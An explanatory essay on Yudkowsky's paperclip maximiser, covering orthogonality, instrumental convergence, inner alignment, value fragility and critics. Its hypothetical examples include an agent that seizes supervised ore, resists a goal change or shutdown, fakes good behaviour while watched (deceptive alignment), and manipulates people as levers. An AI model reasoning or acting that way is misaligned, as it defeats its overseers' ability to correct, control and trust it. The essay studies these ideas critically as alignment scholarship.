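# Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser as an illustration of alien values in AI agents

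## What the paperclip maximiser is and where it came from

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about an artificial intelligence (AI), usually imagined as far more capable than any human, whose only aim is to bring about as many paperclips as possible. The machine works correctly and bears nobody ill will. Its skill at planning makes it dangerous, because people, their cities and their planet are all made of material that could become paperclips.

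Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has used the example since at least 2003 to argue that a highly capable agent need not share human values, need not feel anything for other minds, and may have no reason of its own to cooperate with them. He illustrates the last point by making the machine an opponent in a game, the Prisoner's Dilemma. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) wrote about the paperclips in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published a few months after Yudkowsky's earliest known mention of them. The example has since become the standard illustration of an AI that is dangerous without being malicious, and it has been made into an online game. It also has many critics. Some think that greater intelligence would bring better values, some that no real training process would produce anything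 so single-minded, and some that even an agent with such a goal could keep a bargain. Much of the disagreement depends on exactly what the agent is, and the popular version of the story is partly wrong about that.

### How the agent chooses

An *expected utility maximiser* is an agent that gives every possible outcome a score, weights each score by how probable the outcome is if it takes a given action, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total. The paperclip maximiser is the special case in which the score is a count of paperclips. It picks the action *a* for which this sum is largest:

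Σ P(*o* | *a*) × N(*o*), over all outcomes *o*

Here P(*o* | *a*) is the probability the agent assigns to outcome *o* if it takes action *a*, and N(*o*) is the number of paperclips in that outcome.

Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, an online encyclopedia entry that Yudkowsky wrote with others, gives a slightly more exact version. The agent's score is linear in the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. A paperclip that survives a thousand years counts a thousand times as much as one that rusts away in a year, so the agent has a reason to preserve the paperclips it has. Because the score is linear, the billionth paperclip counts for exactly as much as the first, and the agent never has enough, which is not how most human appetites work. The agent also values a one-in-five chance of a hundred paperclips exactly as much as twenty paperclips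 for certain.

Arbital's definition of a paperclip maximiser allows for a "bounded" one, which has limited computing power, overlooks some options and misjudges others. When it has worked out the consequences of two actions, it only has to prefer the one it expects to produce more paperclips. The word "wants" can apply to it even if it has no feelings about paperclips. In MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), the transcript of a podcast conversation, Yudkowsky describes the whole machine as a system that repeatedly works out what leads to the greatest number of paperclips and then does it.

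Paperclips are this agent's *terminal goal*, something it wants for its own sake. Steel, electricity and a knowledge of metallurgy are *instrumental goals*, which it wants only because they help it reach another goal. People confuse the two without noticing, as in a February 2004 exchange on SL4, a mailing list about the future of AI. Keith Henson suggested that a machine that considered what paperclips are used for might switch from metal to plastic, start making report covers, and finally give up on fastening paper and make magnetic media. Yudkowsky (2004) replied in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" Henson was treating paperclips as a way of holding paper together, as humans do, but the agent doesn't want them for any further purpose. In Yudkowsky's phrase, "the target is constant, only the aim gets updated", so the agent can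 learn everything about offices and revise all its plans accordingly, but it will still want paperclips.

The example relies on two general claims about agents. One is the *orthogonality thesis*, which says that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any terminal goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph, where a point can move along one axis without moving along the other. Yudkowsky thinks Bostrom coined the name. In MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky says that an arbitrarily powerful intelligence, with no defect in that intelligence, can pursue "arbitrary tractable goals". The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) quotes a shorter version that Yudkowsky put to him, in which the goal has to be "compact". Both adjectives presumably exclude goals too unwieldy for any agent to represent or act on. The thesis is about which minds could exist. Yudkowsky's case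 that a capable agent need not want what humans want must separately address which minds engineers are likely to build.

The other claim is *instrumental convergence*: agents with very different terminal goals will want many of the same means, such as resources and survival. Arbital's list for the paperclip maximiser includes matter, energy, the technology to colonise other galaxies, and the science needed to build that technology. A machine that wanted postage stamps would start by seeking much the same things. Both machines would also need to survive. Yudkowsky likes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line about a robot sent out for coffee, "You can't bring the coffee if you're dead", which means that even this robot has a reason not to let anyone switch it off. Greater intelligence is another such means, since a more intelligent machine makes more paperclips. The maximiser's use of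 matter is what endangers humans. As Yudkowsky told Caplan, it "doesn't hate you but you're made out of atoms" that it can use, so leaving a person alive would mean making fewer paperclips.

### Supervision, ore and staples

An example with made-up numbers shows how little the agent needs to behave alarmingly. Suppose a paperclip maximiser works under human supervision, near a large stock of ore that its supervisors are keeping for other purposes. If it carries on as it is, it will certainly make 10 million paperclips. If it tries to seize the ore, it has a 20% chance of making 100 million paperclips and an 80% chance of making none, because the supervisors stop it and shut it down. It could also accept the supervisors' offer to give it a new goal, making staples.

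| Action | Calculation | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| Stay under supervision | 1 × 10 million | 10 million |
| Seize the ore | 0.2 × 100 million + 0.8 × 0 | 20 million |
| Accept the staples goal | 1 × 0 | 0 |

The agent seizes the ore because doing so gives the higher expected number of paperclips, even with an 80% chance that it will be destroyed before making any. It does not act out of hostility, since its calculation gives no weight to harming or helping the supervisors. If the seizure would injure them, the expected total would still be 20 million. If a harmless method had a 21% chance of success, the agent would choose that method for the extra paperclips rather than out of kindness.

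If supervisors try to repair a paperclip maximiser by offering it a new goal, such as making staples, the agent has to judge the offer by the goal it has now. It would value a world full of staples after the change, but by its current goal a world with staples and no paperclips scores zero. Bostrom argues more generally that if an agent's top goal is X, and it expects that changing itself to want Y would make X less likely, it will not rationally make the change. He meant this partly as reassurance, because a *superintelligence* (a mind far better than the best humans at practically every intellectual task) that started out friendly would stay friendly for the same reason. He limits the argument to agents with a definite, clearly identified top goal, and doubts that humans have one.

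Bostrom writes that changing one's top goal is "generally" irrational, and the ore example shows why he needs the qualifier. Suppose the supervisors could guarantee 30 million paperclips from another factory in return for the switch to staples. Seizing the ore would still yield only 20 million, so the agent would accept the switch without resisting. It protects its goal only because doing so usually leads to more paperclips.

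The agent's choice depends on *p*, the chance that a seizure succeeds. Seizing the ore is worth *p* × 100 million and supervision is worth 10 million, so the two are equal when *p* is 10%. If the supervisors fit a better lock that lowers *p* to 9%, the attempt is worth only 9 million and the agent keeps working under supervision. Its goal is the same as it was at 20%, but anyone who watched it only after the lock was fitted would have trouble telling it from a machine that cared about what its supervisors wanted.

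Some of this recklessness comes from the linear score, though. If an agent instead scores an outcome by the square root of the number of paperclips, each extra paperclip matters a little less. Supervision then scores about 3,162, and the seizure scores 0.2 × 10,000, or 2,000, so the agent stays under supervision until its chance of success rises above roughly 32%. This agent is more cautious, but its goal is just as pointless from a human point of view.

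### Who thought of it first

The earliest known mention of the idea is in a message Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to the Extropians mailing list, a discussion group for enthusiasts of future technology. He was writing about hostile AIs, and imagined one that was nothing but "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that such a thing seems extremely stupid to humans only because they judge it with their whole moral make-up. Forum readers, one of them with an AI system's help, have searched the archives of this list and of SL4 for an older mention and found none. That is decent evidence that there isn't one, but far from conclusive, since the Extropians list began in 1991 and its early discussions were private. Yudkowsky believes that an older and fuller message exists. In February 2023 he offered $200 to whoever could find it, and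 nobody seems to have claimed the money.

Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that ran from late July to early August 2003, and it appeared in the proceedings. A lead of less than five months is weak evidence of who had the idea first, because people write conference papers well before they deliver them. Bostrom cites Yudkowsky twice in the paper, on other matters, and doesn't credit anyone with the paperclip example. When Harris asked about the origin in 2018, Yudkowsky answered, according to MIRI's transcript, "As far as I know, it's me", and immediately added, "It could still be Bostrom."

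The editors of LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded, have also changed whom they credit with the idea. LessWrong's *Paperclip Maximizer*, the edit history of the forum's wiki entry, shows them first crediting Bostrom's paper, then conversations between the two men in about 2003, then Yudkowsky's posts to the Extropians list. The second version is quite believable, since the two were already arguing on that list in December 1998 about whether AIs would be moral. Yudkowsky took what now looks like the wrong side. Bostrom had written that people would want to make sure the machines were kind to humans, and Yudkowsky replied that making sure of it "would be immoral". He thought then that a properly built AI would be a "tight chain of pure logic seeking out the correct answers", and that nobody should interfere with its conclusions.

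According to Yudkowsky in MIRI's transcript, he came up with the paperclip example in reply to someone who asked what right humans have to constrain things smarter than themselves, when those things would surely create something very worthwhile. He told Harris that he has a great deal of sympathy for this sentiment but thinks it is factually wrong about what a random AI does when someone makes it much bigger. He had held a very similar view himself a little over four years before the earliest surviving mention of the paperclips.

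Yudkowsky was the first person known to use the paperclip maximiser, and Bostrom was the first to publish it. It is not known who had the idea first, and there may be no clear answer if it came up in conversation.

### A wrong order or a goal nobody chose

Bostrom's paper mentions paperclips twice. The first mention is in a list of ways artificial minds might differ from human ones, where he says a superintelligence could have "something completely arbitrary", such as making paperclips, as its sole goal, and would resist any attempt to change it. He doesn't explain there how it would get such a goal, but later he describes a well-meaning team of programmers who make a big mistake in designing the goal system. The resulting machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. He concludes that people need to be careful what they wish for from a superintelligence,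 because they might get it.

In the usual retelling, the mistake is cruder. Somebody puts an AI in charge of a paperclip factory and tells it to make paperclips, and it obeys too well. Yudkowsky thinks this version misses the point, and in MIRI's transcript he gives two reasons. He says the first general AI will come from a research laboratory whose staff are trying to build one, rather than waking up spontaneously in a factory, and that those staff "are not dumb enough to tell their AI to make paperclips." He worries that it is technically hard to get an AI to have a particular goal, to keep it, and to act on it in the real world, so the builders may ask for something sensible and get something else. In the original scenario, as he remembers it, nobody asks for paperclips. The AI ends up with a "randomly rolled utility function" whose maximum happens to be a tiny molecular shape that looks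 like a paperclip.

Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting a very large set of numbers until its outputs score well, and whatever goal the finished system has is a by-product of those adjustments rather than something they wrote in. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)* describes the two readings of the paperclip maximiser in researchers' current terms. In an *outer alignment* failure, humans specify the wrong goal. In an *inner alignment* failure, they specify one goal, but the AI's internal processes settle on another that looks completely arbitrary to humans. The entry's new title reflects Yudkowsky's preference for the second reading. *Molecular squiggle* is his later name for the worthless tiny object that a misaligned AI might end up wanting to make, and unlike “paperclip”, it doesn't suggest something a person would ask for.

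The two readings call for different remedies. In the ore example, if the problem is the order, the supervisors can instead tell the agent to count paperclips, subtract heavily for any harm to people, and leave the ore alone. On Yudkowsky's reading, they may have already done so, but training produced an agent that scores outcomes without subtracting for harm, so more careful wording would not help.

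The evidence that Yudkowsky intended the paperclip maximiser to illustrate inner alignment failure from the start is mainly his own later statement. LessWrong's editors seem to have noticed this. One version of the site's entry stated as fact that this was the intended lesson, and a later edit changed the wording to "Yudkowsky has since stated" that it was. The surviving early texts fit either that reading or a warning about choosing the wrong goal. The known passage from March 2003 describes a machine devoted to paperclips without explaining how it got that way. In the 2004 exchange with Henson, Yudkowsky remarked that anyone who wants something besides paperclips "should not build a paperclip optimization process", which if anything sounds like advice about choosing the right goal. In 2003, Bostrom attributed the outcome to a mistake in designing the goal system, not to programmers asking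 for paperclips. That is closer to Yudkowsky's scenario than to the story of a factory AI that does what it was told. The two men's views were probably closer at the time than the later dispute suggests.

Yudkowsky explains the choice of a paperclip by the shape of the molecule. According to LessWrong's entry, paperclips were suitable because nobody is likely to build a paperclip maximiser and because paperclips carry little emotional charge, unlike curing cancer or winning wars.

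On either reading, the paperclip stands for what Yudkowsky, speaking to Harris, called "something that is worthless even from a very cosmopolitan perspective". He accepts that the future might hold things of great value that no human today would understand, but that people would recognise as valuable if they did understand them. A universe of strange art or unfamiliar joys could be valuable in this way, however odd it looked, and would then not count as paperclips. *Alien values*, in this sense, are only those terminal goals whose fulfilment would be worthless even to a broad-minded human observer, which is a much narrower category than values unlike ours.

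The paperclip maximiser is not a forecast that an AI will make paperclips. According to a comment beneath Arbital's entry, people in the field who warn that a project will end in a paperclip maximiser usually mean that the AI will have a goal that isn't very close to what humans prefer, and will pursue it so hard that the resulting world is worth as little as a world of paperclips. They don't necessarily expect the goal to be as simple or silly as making paperclips. The small size of the squiggles is also a loose guess. If a goal awards one point per object, the most efficient way to score is to make each object as small as it can be while still counting. Asked for odds in an online discussion, Yudkowsky put the chance that an uncontrolled superintelligence would spend most of its resources on tiny squiggles at about one in four, and admitted that he had never considered the question before.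 His argument doesn't depend on the answer, and would apply equally to nickel squiggles the size of a solar system.

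## Yudkowsky's case that a capable agent need not want what humans want

Yudkowsky has argued since the 2000s that a very intelligent machine could keep a goal as stupid-looking as making paperclips, which many people find hard to believe. He makes two arguments that are easy to confuse. The first, about which minds could exist, is that skill at planning does not determine what the planner wants, and that no argument would win over every possible planner. The second is about which minds engineers are likely to produce. Human values came out of a peculiar history, training does not reliably give a machine the goal its trainers intended, and a goal close to human values may still lead to a worthless future. A reader can accept from the first argument that a paperclip maximiser is possible and still expect real AIs to turn out kind.

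### Making paperclips for money

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky imagines aliens who credibly offer a million dollars for every paperclip anyone makes. He observes that the offer would pose no special intellectual difficulty. People would estimate how many paperclips each plan would yield and look for a plan that yields more. They would still eat, and they would study metallurgy if it helped, because starving or ignorant people make fewer paperclips. None of this reasoning depends on why they want the paperclips, so another agent could reason the same way without being paid, and act on the results.

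Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, make the same point about tiny titanium cubes in *Orthogonality*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone who has to sell titanium cubes to feed a family won't stop because cubes are boring, unless another job pays as much. They argue that for every mind that could work out how to make cubes for pay, some other possible mind has the same calculations "hooked right into the action system".

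This gives a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that some possible agent pursues paperclips. The strong claim is that such an agent needs no special twist or defect, and would be at least as good at making paperclips as a superintelligence paid to make them. The strong claim would be false if an agent could go on wanting paperclips only by never noticing how pointless they are. That blind spot would limit its intelligence, and the paid superintelligence, which lacks it, would plan better. Yudkowsky thinks the agent needs no such blind spot, because thinking about pointlessness doesn't change the number of paperclips.

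The thesis covers only tractable goals. This excludes goals such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, which no agent could achieve however much it was paid. Yudkowsky claims that at least one suitable agent design exists for each tractable goal, not that every design can hold every goal. His example of a limited design is AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can care only about its own sensory input, such as a reward signal, and that engineers could not easily alter to care about diamonds out in the world.

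In the discussion beneath Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a longer version of the same article, Yudkowsky stood by a 99% probability for the strong claim. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano called that "way too high", though he thought a looser version of the claim was very likely. But he also thought that if some goals are incompatible with very high intelligence, human values are more likely to be among them than making paperclips is. Perhaps a powerful system that retrains itself could keep only goals about its own sense data, since those are the only ones it can check properly.

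An agent of this kind need not be confused about morality. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a cube maximiser could easily pass a written exam in ethics. Yudkowsky connects this with the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who noticed that statements about what is never seem to yield a conclusion about what ought to be unless the premises already include an "ought". "How many paperclips will this plan produce?" is a purely factual question, and a paperclip maximiser only needs to answer questions of that kind. It never works out what human life is worth, so taking a person apart for the atoms doesn't express a low opinion of human life. For the same reason, its behaviour isn't evidence that human morality is arbitrary. Yudkowsky says explicitly that the thesis doesn't require moral relativism, although it does conflict with the view that anyone who truly understood what is right would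 be moved to do it.

### The pebble-sorters

Yudkowsky presented the argument as a story, *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, in August 2008. An imaginary species cares above all about sorting pebbles into correct heaps. Its members can't explain what makes a heap correct, but they agree about small ones, such as 23 or 29. Three thousand years ago, a leader named Biko made a heap of 91 and declared it correct. His followers copied it for centuries, until educated opinion turned against 91 and people scattered every such heap. Much later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher set a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19, and the side that had favoured 1,957 reluctantly conceded.

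The reader can see, as the pebble-sorters never have, that a heap is correct if its number of pebbles is prime, meaning divisible only by 1 and itself. Heaps of 91 and 1,957 are incorrect because 91 is 7 × 13 and 1,957 is 19 × 103.

The pebble-sorters are about to build self-improving AIs. A few relativists warn that the machines might decide in favour of heaps of 8. Almost everyone else finds this absurd, since a mind the size of a planet would surely see that 8 is wrong. Even if Biko had built an AI to make heaps of 91, they reason, it would eventually have become smart enough to notice the error and rewrite its own goal. As evidence, they point out that their nearest animal relatives make heaps of 2 or 3, and occasionally, mistakenly, 9, while fish make no heaps at all. They conclude that "Smarter minds equal smarter heaps" and continue with the project.

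The pebble-sorters' trend is real, but every mind that made correct heaps already cared about heaps. A superintelligence would know which numbers are prime but would have no reason to sort pebbles accordingly. On Yudkowsky's view, someone who expects a kind AI because humanity has made moral progress is making the pebble-sorters' mistake.

One reader objected in the story's comments that a superintelligence would easily work out what its makers meant by "correct", so if they programmed it to make correct heaps, it would never make a heap of 8. That is true, but it assumes the makers managed to give the machine the goal they intended. Biko's AI would understand prime numbers just as well and keep making heaps of 91.

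The story leaves open why a good enough argument couldn't change such a machine's mind. Yudkowsky explains in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* that a mind is a physical system and its agreement is a physical event. He imagines a mind in which a transistor outputs +3 volts when the mind accepts an argument. An engineer could build a nearly identical mind with a trapdoor under that transistor, and a little grey man who climbs out at the crucial moment and sets the output to −3 volts. The altered mind rejects the same argument. To convince every possible mind, an argument would have to stop the grey man by some means that nobody had built into the machine. Yudkowsky concludes that compulsion is "a property of minds" rather than of arguments.

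Yudkowsky thinks people resist this idea because they imagine a ghost in the machine, a reasonable inner self that reads the program and can overrule it, when there is only the program. He says he made a version of this mistake himself when he was younger.

He also argues from the number of possible minds. There are 2 to the power of a trillion ways to describe a mind in a trillion bits, so any claim about all of those minds has that many chances to be false.

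However, both arguments work equally well for arithmetic. A grey man could reject 2 + 2 = 4, and among so many possible minds some presumably believe that the answer is 5, yet hardly anyone would expect a superintelligence to believe it. Yudkowsky largely grants this objection in Arbital's longer article. He accepts that the size of the space of possible minds supports at best an "ultraweak" version of the orthogonality thesis for someone who doesn't already believe it. He therefore needs to explain how wanting paperclips differs from getting sums wrong, and his explanation is fairly good. A machine that believes 2 + 2 = 5 will miscount its ore and botch its factories, so the error hinders it whatever its goal is, and it has a reason to check its beliefs against the world and correct them. Wanting paperclips does not make an agent any worse at science or at pretending to be nice, and no measurement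 it takes will lead it to expect more paperclips from wanting something else.

### From possible to likely

Engineers do not pick a mind at random from all the possible ones, so nothing so far shows that a paperclip maximiser is probable. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses people who worry about AI of defending the modest claim that high intelligence and bad goals can go together, then drawing conclusions that need the much bolder claim that intelligence and goals have almost nothing to do with each other.

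The charge may be fair to some popular accounts, but Yudkowsky is careful on this point in his own article. He writes that orthogonality has no bearing on whether a researcher would want to build a nice AI or one that makes paperclips. He and Soares also write that it doesn't settle how easy it is to instil a given goal. If the thesis is true, a nice AI is possible, but so is a failed attempt to build one, and the machine's intelligence would not correct the failure. To show that failure is likely, he has to turn to how minds come about.

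Evolution is the only process known to have produced human values. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, another page of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that much of the result looks accidental. They trace friendship to the need for allies in a tribe, and romantic love to the mating patterns of human ancestors. These feelings formed before those ancestors could reason about such things, and they blurred into a general goodwill that can extend to strangers. Aliens who became good at mathematics before they began living in large groups might have evolved more exact feelings, favouring a relative who shares 50% of their origins over one who shares 12.5% and feeling nothing for outsiders. Accidents of culture also shaped human values. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the Christian belief in the equality of souls before God did a lot to end slavery, and they doubt that every possible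 course of history would have ended it.

Yudkowsky compares human drives to the blood in a human arm. Someone who had only seen biological arms might expect a robot arm to need soft skin and blood vessels, since living arms can't work without them. But robot arms work using metal and electricity. An AI could similarly achieve what a drive helps humans achieve without having that drive.

This is informed speculation from a single case, because nobody has a second intelligent species to compare. The authors say they would be saddened but not shocked to learn that only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders like us, and that they think such care is much more likely in aliens than in an AI. The history they describe gives good reason to doubt that kindness comes automatically with intelligence. It is weaker evidence about machines that learn from human writing, which already contains much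 of what that history produced.

### What training selects for

Evolution is also Yudkowsky and Soares's main analogy for training. Natural selection favoured whatever led to more surviving descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception to have sex without having children. Yudkowsky explained the mechanism in an earlier essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*. An animal's brain cannot foresee that a child who eats fatty food now will live through the winter, so natural selection instead produced brains that find fat and sugar rewarding in themselves. Liking the taste led to more descendants while such food was scarce. Then people invented Oreos and Doritos, Soares's examples on the podcast Clearer Thinking, and could enjoy the taste without the benefit. Biologists understand what evolution selected them for, but they don't feel obliged to want it.

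AI developers can score what a system does, but they have no direct way to score what it wants. Suppose the supervisors in the ore example had trained their agent by rewarding it whenever it left the ore alone. An agent that respected their wishes, an agent that wanted only their approval, and a paperclip maximiser that had noticed them watching would all get full marks. Training could not select between them on the basis of their scores. The difference would show only when the agent got a real chance to take the ore.

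The supervisors can't easily settle the matter by looking inside the model, either. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* compares training to growing a plant, which a gardener can do with water, soil and sunlight while knowing very little about DNA. According to the summary, engineers know even less about how a model's billions of numbers produce its behaviour.

Soares says that "you don't get what you train for", which is also the title of the book's fourth chapter. On the *Orthogonality* page, he and Yudkowsky make the stronger claim that the only preferences training makes unusually easy to instil are "complex, weird, and unintended ones". The analogy with evolution can't establish this by itself, because contraception shows only that a process can select hard for one thing and produce minds that want another, not how often this happens. Critics also dispute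 how closely training resembles evolution, and *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes animal breeding as a closer match.

Robin Hanson, an economist and critic of the book, paraphrases its reasoning in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025): just as it would have been very hard to predict that humans would like ice cream or sex with contraception, training an AI doesn't let anyone predict what it will want long afterwards. But an unpredictable goal could still be good, so Yudkowsky also needs a reason to think that most goals other than the intended ones are bad, even those very close to them.

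### When a goal is nearly right

Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* (January 2009) that leaving out one part of human value can destroy nearly all of it. A mind with almost every human value except the dislike of repetition might find one superb experience and replay it until the end of time. Another might want the feelings that people enjoy but not the events those feelings are about, so it would feel that it had made a great discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third might make real discoveries but place no value on conscious experience, so nobody would be there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he is not sure this third mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him. Elsewhere he compares getting 90% of human values right with dialling nine of the ten digits of his phone number, which doesn't reach someone who is 90% similar to him.

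In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a successful mind need not dislike repetition in order to learn. They imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to make it from. It might spend its first million years using up one galaxy to try every plausible kind, never the same one twice. Once further improvements became negligible, it would turn all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that kind for ever. It would know that a human would be bored, but it would have explored enough for its own purposes and wouldn't care.

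The fragility of human value adds to the case that an AI would probably have alien values, because training would have to capture every indispensable part. Suppose there were ten such parts, and training captured each with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. It would capture all ten only about 35% of the time. Those numbers are invented, though, and the independence is doubtful, since a process that had captured nine human values would probably be well placed to capture the tenth.

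*Value is Fragile* is also more of a conclusion than an argument. Yudkowsky writes that the claim rests on about three-quarters of his earlier blog posts, which he assumes his readers know. His three cases make it believable that leaving out some single values would be ruinous, but they all involve a mind that controls the whole future and pursues its goal to the extreme. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, accepts that alien motives are a real problem in systems that pursue long-term goals extremely hard. He replies that nobody needs to build such systems.

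### Why the goal might be as simple as squiggles

In 2024 the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave an argument for why an AI's desires might end up as simple as squiggles. If training resembles evolution, one might expect them to be a jumble, as human desires are. Ngo was trying to put Yudkowsky's view into terms that made sense to him, and he did not endorse the argument or claim that Yudkowsky would accept it.

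Ngo begins with the idea that intelligence is the ability to find and use patterns. A mind that finds a pattern can store it and a few exceptions instead of every detail, so the more intelligent a mind becomes, the more it compresses what it represents. If it represents its goals the same way, they should become simpler too.

He then tentatively suggests that the simplest goals apply very widely and are ones an agent can score by adding up many separate parts, without considering how the parts affect one another. A goal such as "as many squiggles as possible in this room" may be harder to define than one that covers the universe. "Room" is a human idea with many borderline cases, whereas physics can define the region that a signal travelling at the speed of light could reach. An agent with the simplest sort of goal would try to fill that region with copies of some small pattern.

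Training might not prevent this. An agent that made squiggles in front of its trainers would score badly, but one that understood its situation might behave well for now to gain their trust, which researchers call *deceptive alignment*. Its behaviour would then depend very little on its goal, so low scores would no longer correct the goal, while the pressure towards simplicity would still shape it. Ngo pictures AIs that become increasingly misaligned during training while their behaviour stays the same, even if they started out aligned.

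Ngo finds a human parallel in utilitarians, who hold that people should maximise total welfare. They start with ordinary values such as honesty and kindness, and come to see these as rough approximations to that one goal. The most extreme would fill the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce the most happiness. Ngo thinks a squiggle maximiser would have developed its goal in much the same way, but would fill the universe with something less appealing.

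The weakest step is probably the one from knowledge to goals. A physicist who reduces the motion of the planets to a few laws doesn't start to want fewer things. Ngo admits that he skips some subtleties about which representations get compressed, and he calls arguments about the simplicity of goals "inherently very vague and speculative".

When Yudkowsky joined the discussion, he did not defend the idea that the squiggles would be simple. He wrote that they could just as well be giant mechanical clocks, so long as even a broad-minded observer would find them worthless. He gave his one-in-four estimate for tiny squiggles in the same exchange and warned that it might be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude in either direction. If that applies to the odds, which he gave as 1 to 3, two orders of magnitude either way give a range of about 0.3% to 97%, so the estimate is nearly uninformative.

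Yudkowsky also said that he wouldn't be shocked by goals far more complicated than human ones. He thought training might create preferences much faster than evolution and a lifetime of learning did in humans, and that a good share of them might survive the AI's own reflection, though he thought this much less likely than their being created. If Ngo's argument works, it explains why the worthless thing an AI pursues might be simple, but Yudkowsky's case for its worthlessness doesn't depend on that argument.

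### The charge of caring only about humans

Calling a universe worthless raises the question of whose values are used to judge it. According to the New York Times, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of favouring humans over the digital life of the future. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of *reinforcement learning* (training that makes a system more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high score), has asked whether it would really be so bad if AIs killed everyone and took over. Yudkowsky and Soares quote both men in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, and begin by answering that they do care about those values.

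They write that they care about the welfare of minds in general, including minds that run on transistors and have values nothing like ours. They think humanity should build superintelligence someday, and they would find a future locked into the values of twenty-first-century humans dystopian. But they object that most possible minds don't share this openness. If a mind that wanted only titanium cubes got control first, it would use up the stars that other civilisations need, and alien children would die along with human ones. They can imagine a varied future with room for a few such minds, under safeguards, but they would not give one absolute power.

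Complexity alone would not make such a future worthwhile. In a parable by Soares, an engineer is reassured by the thought that an AI's values will be complex. The AI then kills everyone and fills galaxies with puppet shows in which the puppets never say the same thing twice. The AI has no feelings, and nobody else is left to watch the shows.

Yudkowsky had also argued in *Value is Fragile* that the wish for a future full of strange and wonderful minds is itself a human value, which a paperclip maximiser doesn't have. Anyone who gives up human values for the sake of open-mindedness therefore gives up open-mindedness too.

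This answers the charge of prejudice well, but it doesn't settle the disagreement with Page and Sutton, because it relies on the prediction that a superintelligence built soon would be indifferent to other minds. If training instead tended to produce AIs that valued variety and the company of others, Yudkowsky and Soares would, on their own principles, have much less reason to mourn the future those AIs made, though they would still regard the killing of everyone now alive as a tragedy.

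## Yudkowsky's case that such an agent need not feel sympathy or other human emotions

In *Sympathetic Minds*, an essay of January 2009, Yudkowsky argues that other people's pain would not hurt a paperclip maximiser. It would therefore lack the restraint that usually makes even a person with very strange ambitions hesitate to harm someone who is screaming. The maximiser would notice the pain, and could know exactly how much a person was suffering and what that person would do next, but it would change its plans only if the suffering affected the number of paperclips.

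### Why people wince

The essay depends on a distinction between empathy and sympathy, words that everyday English uses almost interchangeably. Yudkowsky uses *empathy* to mean predicting another mind by putting one's own mind into a similar state. He uses *sympathy* to mean being pleased or hurt by what the other mind feels, so that one is moved to help. A poker player needs empathy but not sympathy. Many psychologists would call Yudkowsky's sympathy "affective empathy".

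Yudkowsky argues that people need empathy because brains are complicated. Someone who studied the brain from scratch, the way physicists studied gravity, would not reach a good theory in a lifetime. But everyone has a working brain of the same kind, and can understand another person by putting their own brain into a similar state and seeing what it does. He connects this with mirror neurons, brain cells that are active both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another animal perform it.

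Yudkowsky guesses that natural selection first favoured sympathy within families. A mother who feels her child's distress will respond to its hunger, cold and fear without needing a separate instinct for each. Sympathy then helped people keep allies, because someone who shares a friend's feelings has a reason to do all sorts of favours, not only to share food as vampire bats do when they donate blood to one another. Natural selection could in principle have produced a more abstract desire for relatives to get what they want, but brains would have needed some definition of "wanting", and they already had the machinery for mirroring others. Yudkowsky thinks sympathy is "on" by default in humans, though he isn't sure, and people can clearly switch it off for enemies.

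Yudkowsky and Soares tell a similar story in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, about a person who sees someone else drop a rock on their own toe. In their account, early humans had to work out who was about to betray them, so they evolved a way of pretending to be somebody else. This mode "isn't perfectly sandboxed away from our own feelings", so the onlooker feels some of the imagined pain and winces. They call this a guess and expect the real history to be more complicated. Their argument requires only that sympathy grew out of a shortcut for predicting other people, and that the shortcut worked because both people had the same kind of brain.

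They argue that an AI can't take this shortcut. It has no toes and no nerves that signal pain, so it can't find out that a stubbed toe hurts by imagining stubbing its own. It has to learn about humans as something unlike itself.

This argument fits a large language model less well than it fits a machine designed from scratch. Humans started with a self and used it to model others. A language model first learns to model people by being trained to predict human text, and its developers then train it further to act as an assistant or agent. It isn't obvious how well this assistant would be separated from the models of people it was built from.

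### A machine with levers

Yudkowsky argues that an AI could instead predict a person by building a separate model of them, perhaps one that runs on quite different algorithms, and keeping the results apart from its own state. "You don't need to become your shoes to understand your shoes," he writes. A computer can easily reassign its resources, whereas a human in a dark room can't use the visual part of the brain for hearing. Forcing its own mind to resemble a frightened human's would be messy and risky, and the AI would gain nothing by it.

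He then imagines a paperclip maximiser that is still too weak to get everything its own way and has to deal with humans. It treats them as parts of its environment, works out how they respond to various stimuli, and does whatever will make them well disposed towards it. To picture how it sees people, he suggests imagining being a useful machine with levers, something like a woodsaw, rather than imagining hatred, which is an attitude human brains already know how to take. Some levers make the machine produce coins, and others might make it fire a bullet. Its internal state persists between pulls, so their order matters. An operator might study such a machine for years without wondering how it felt.

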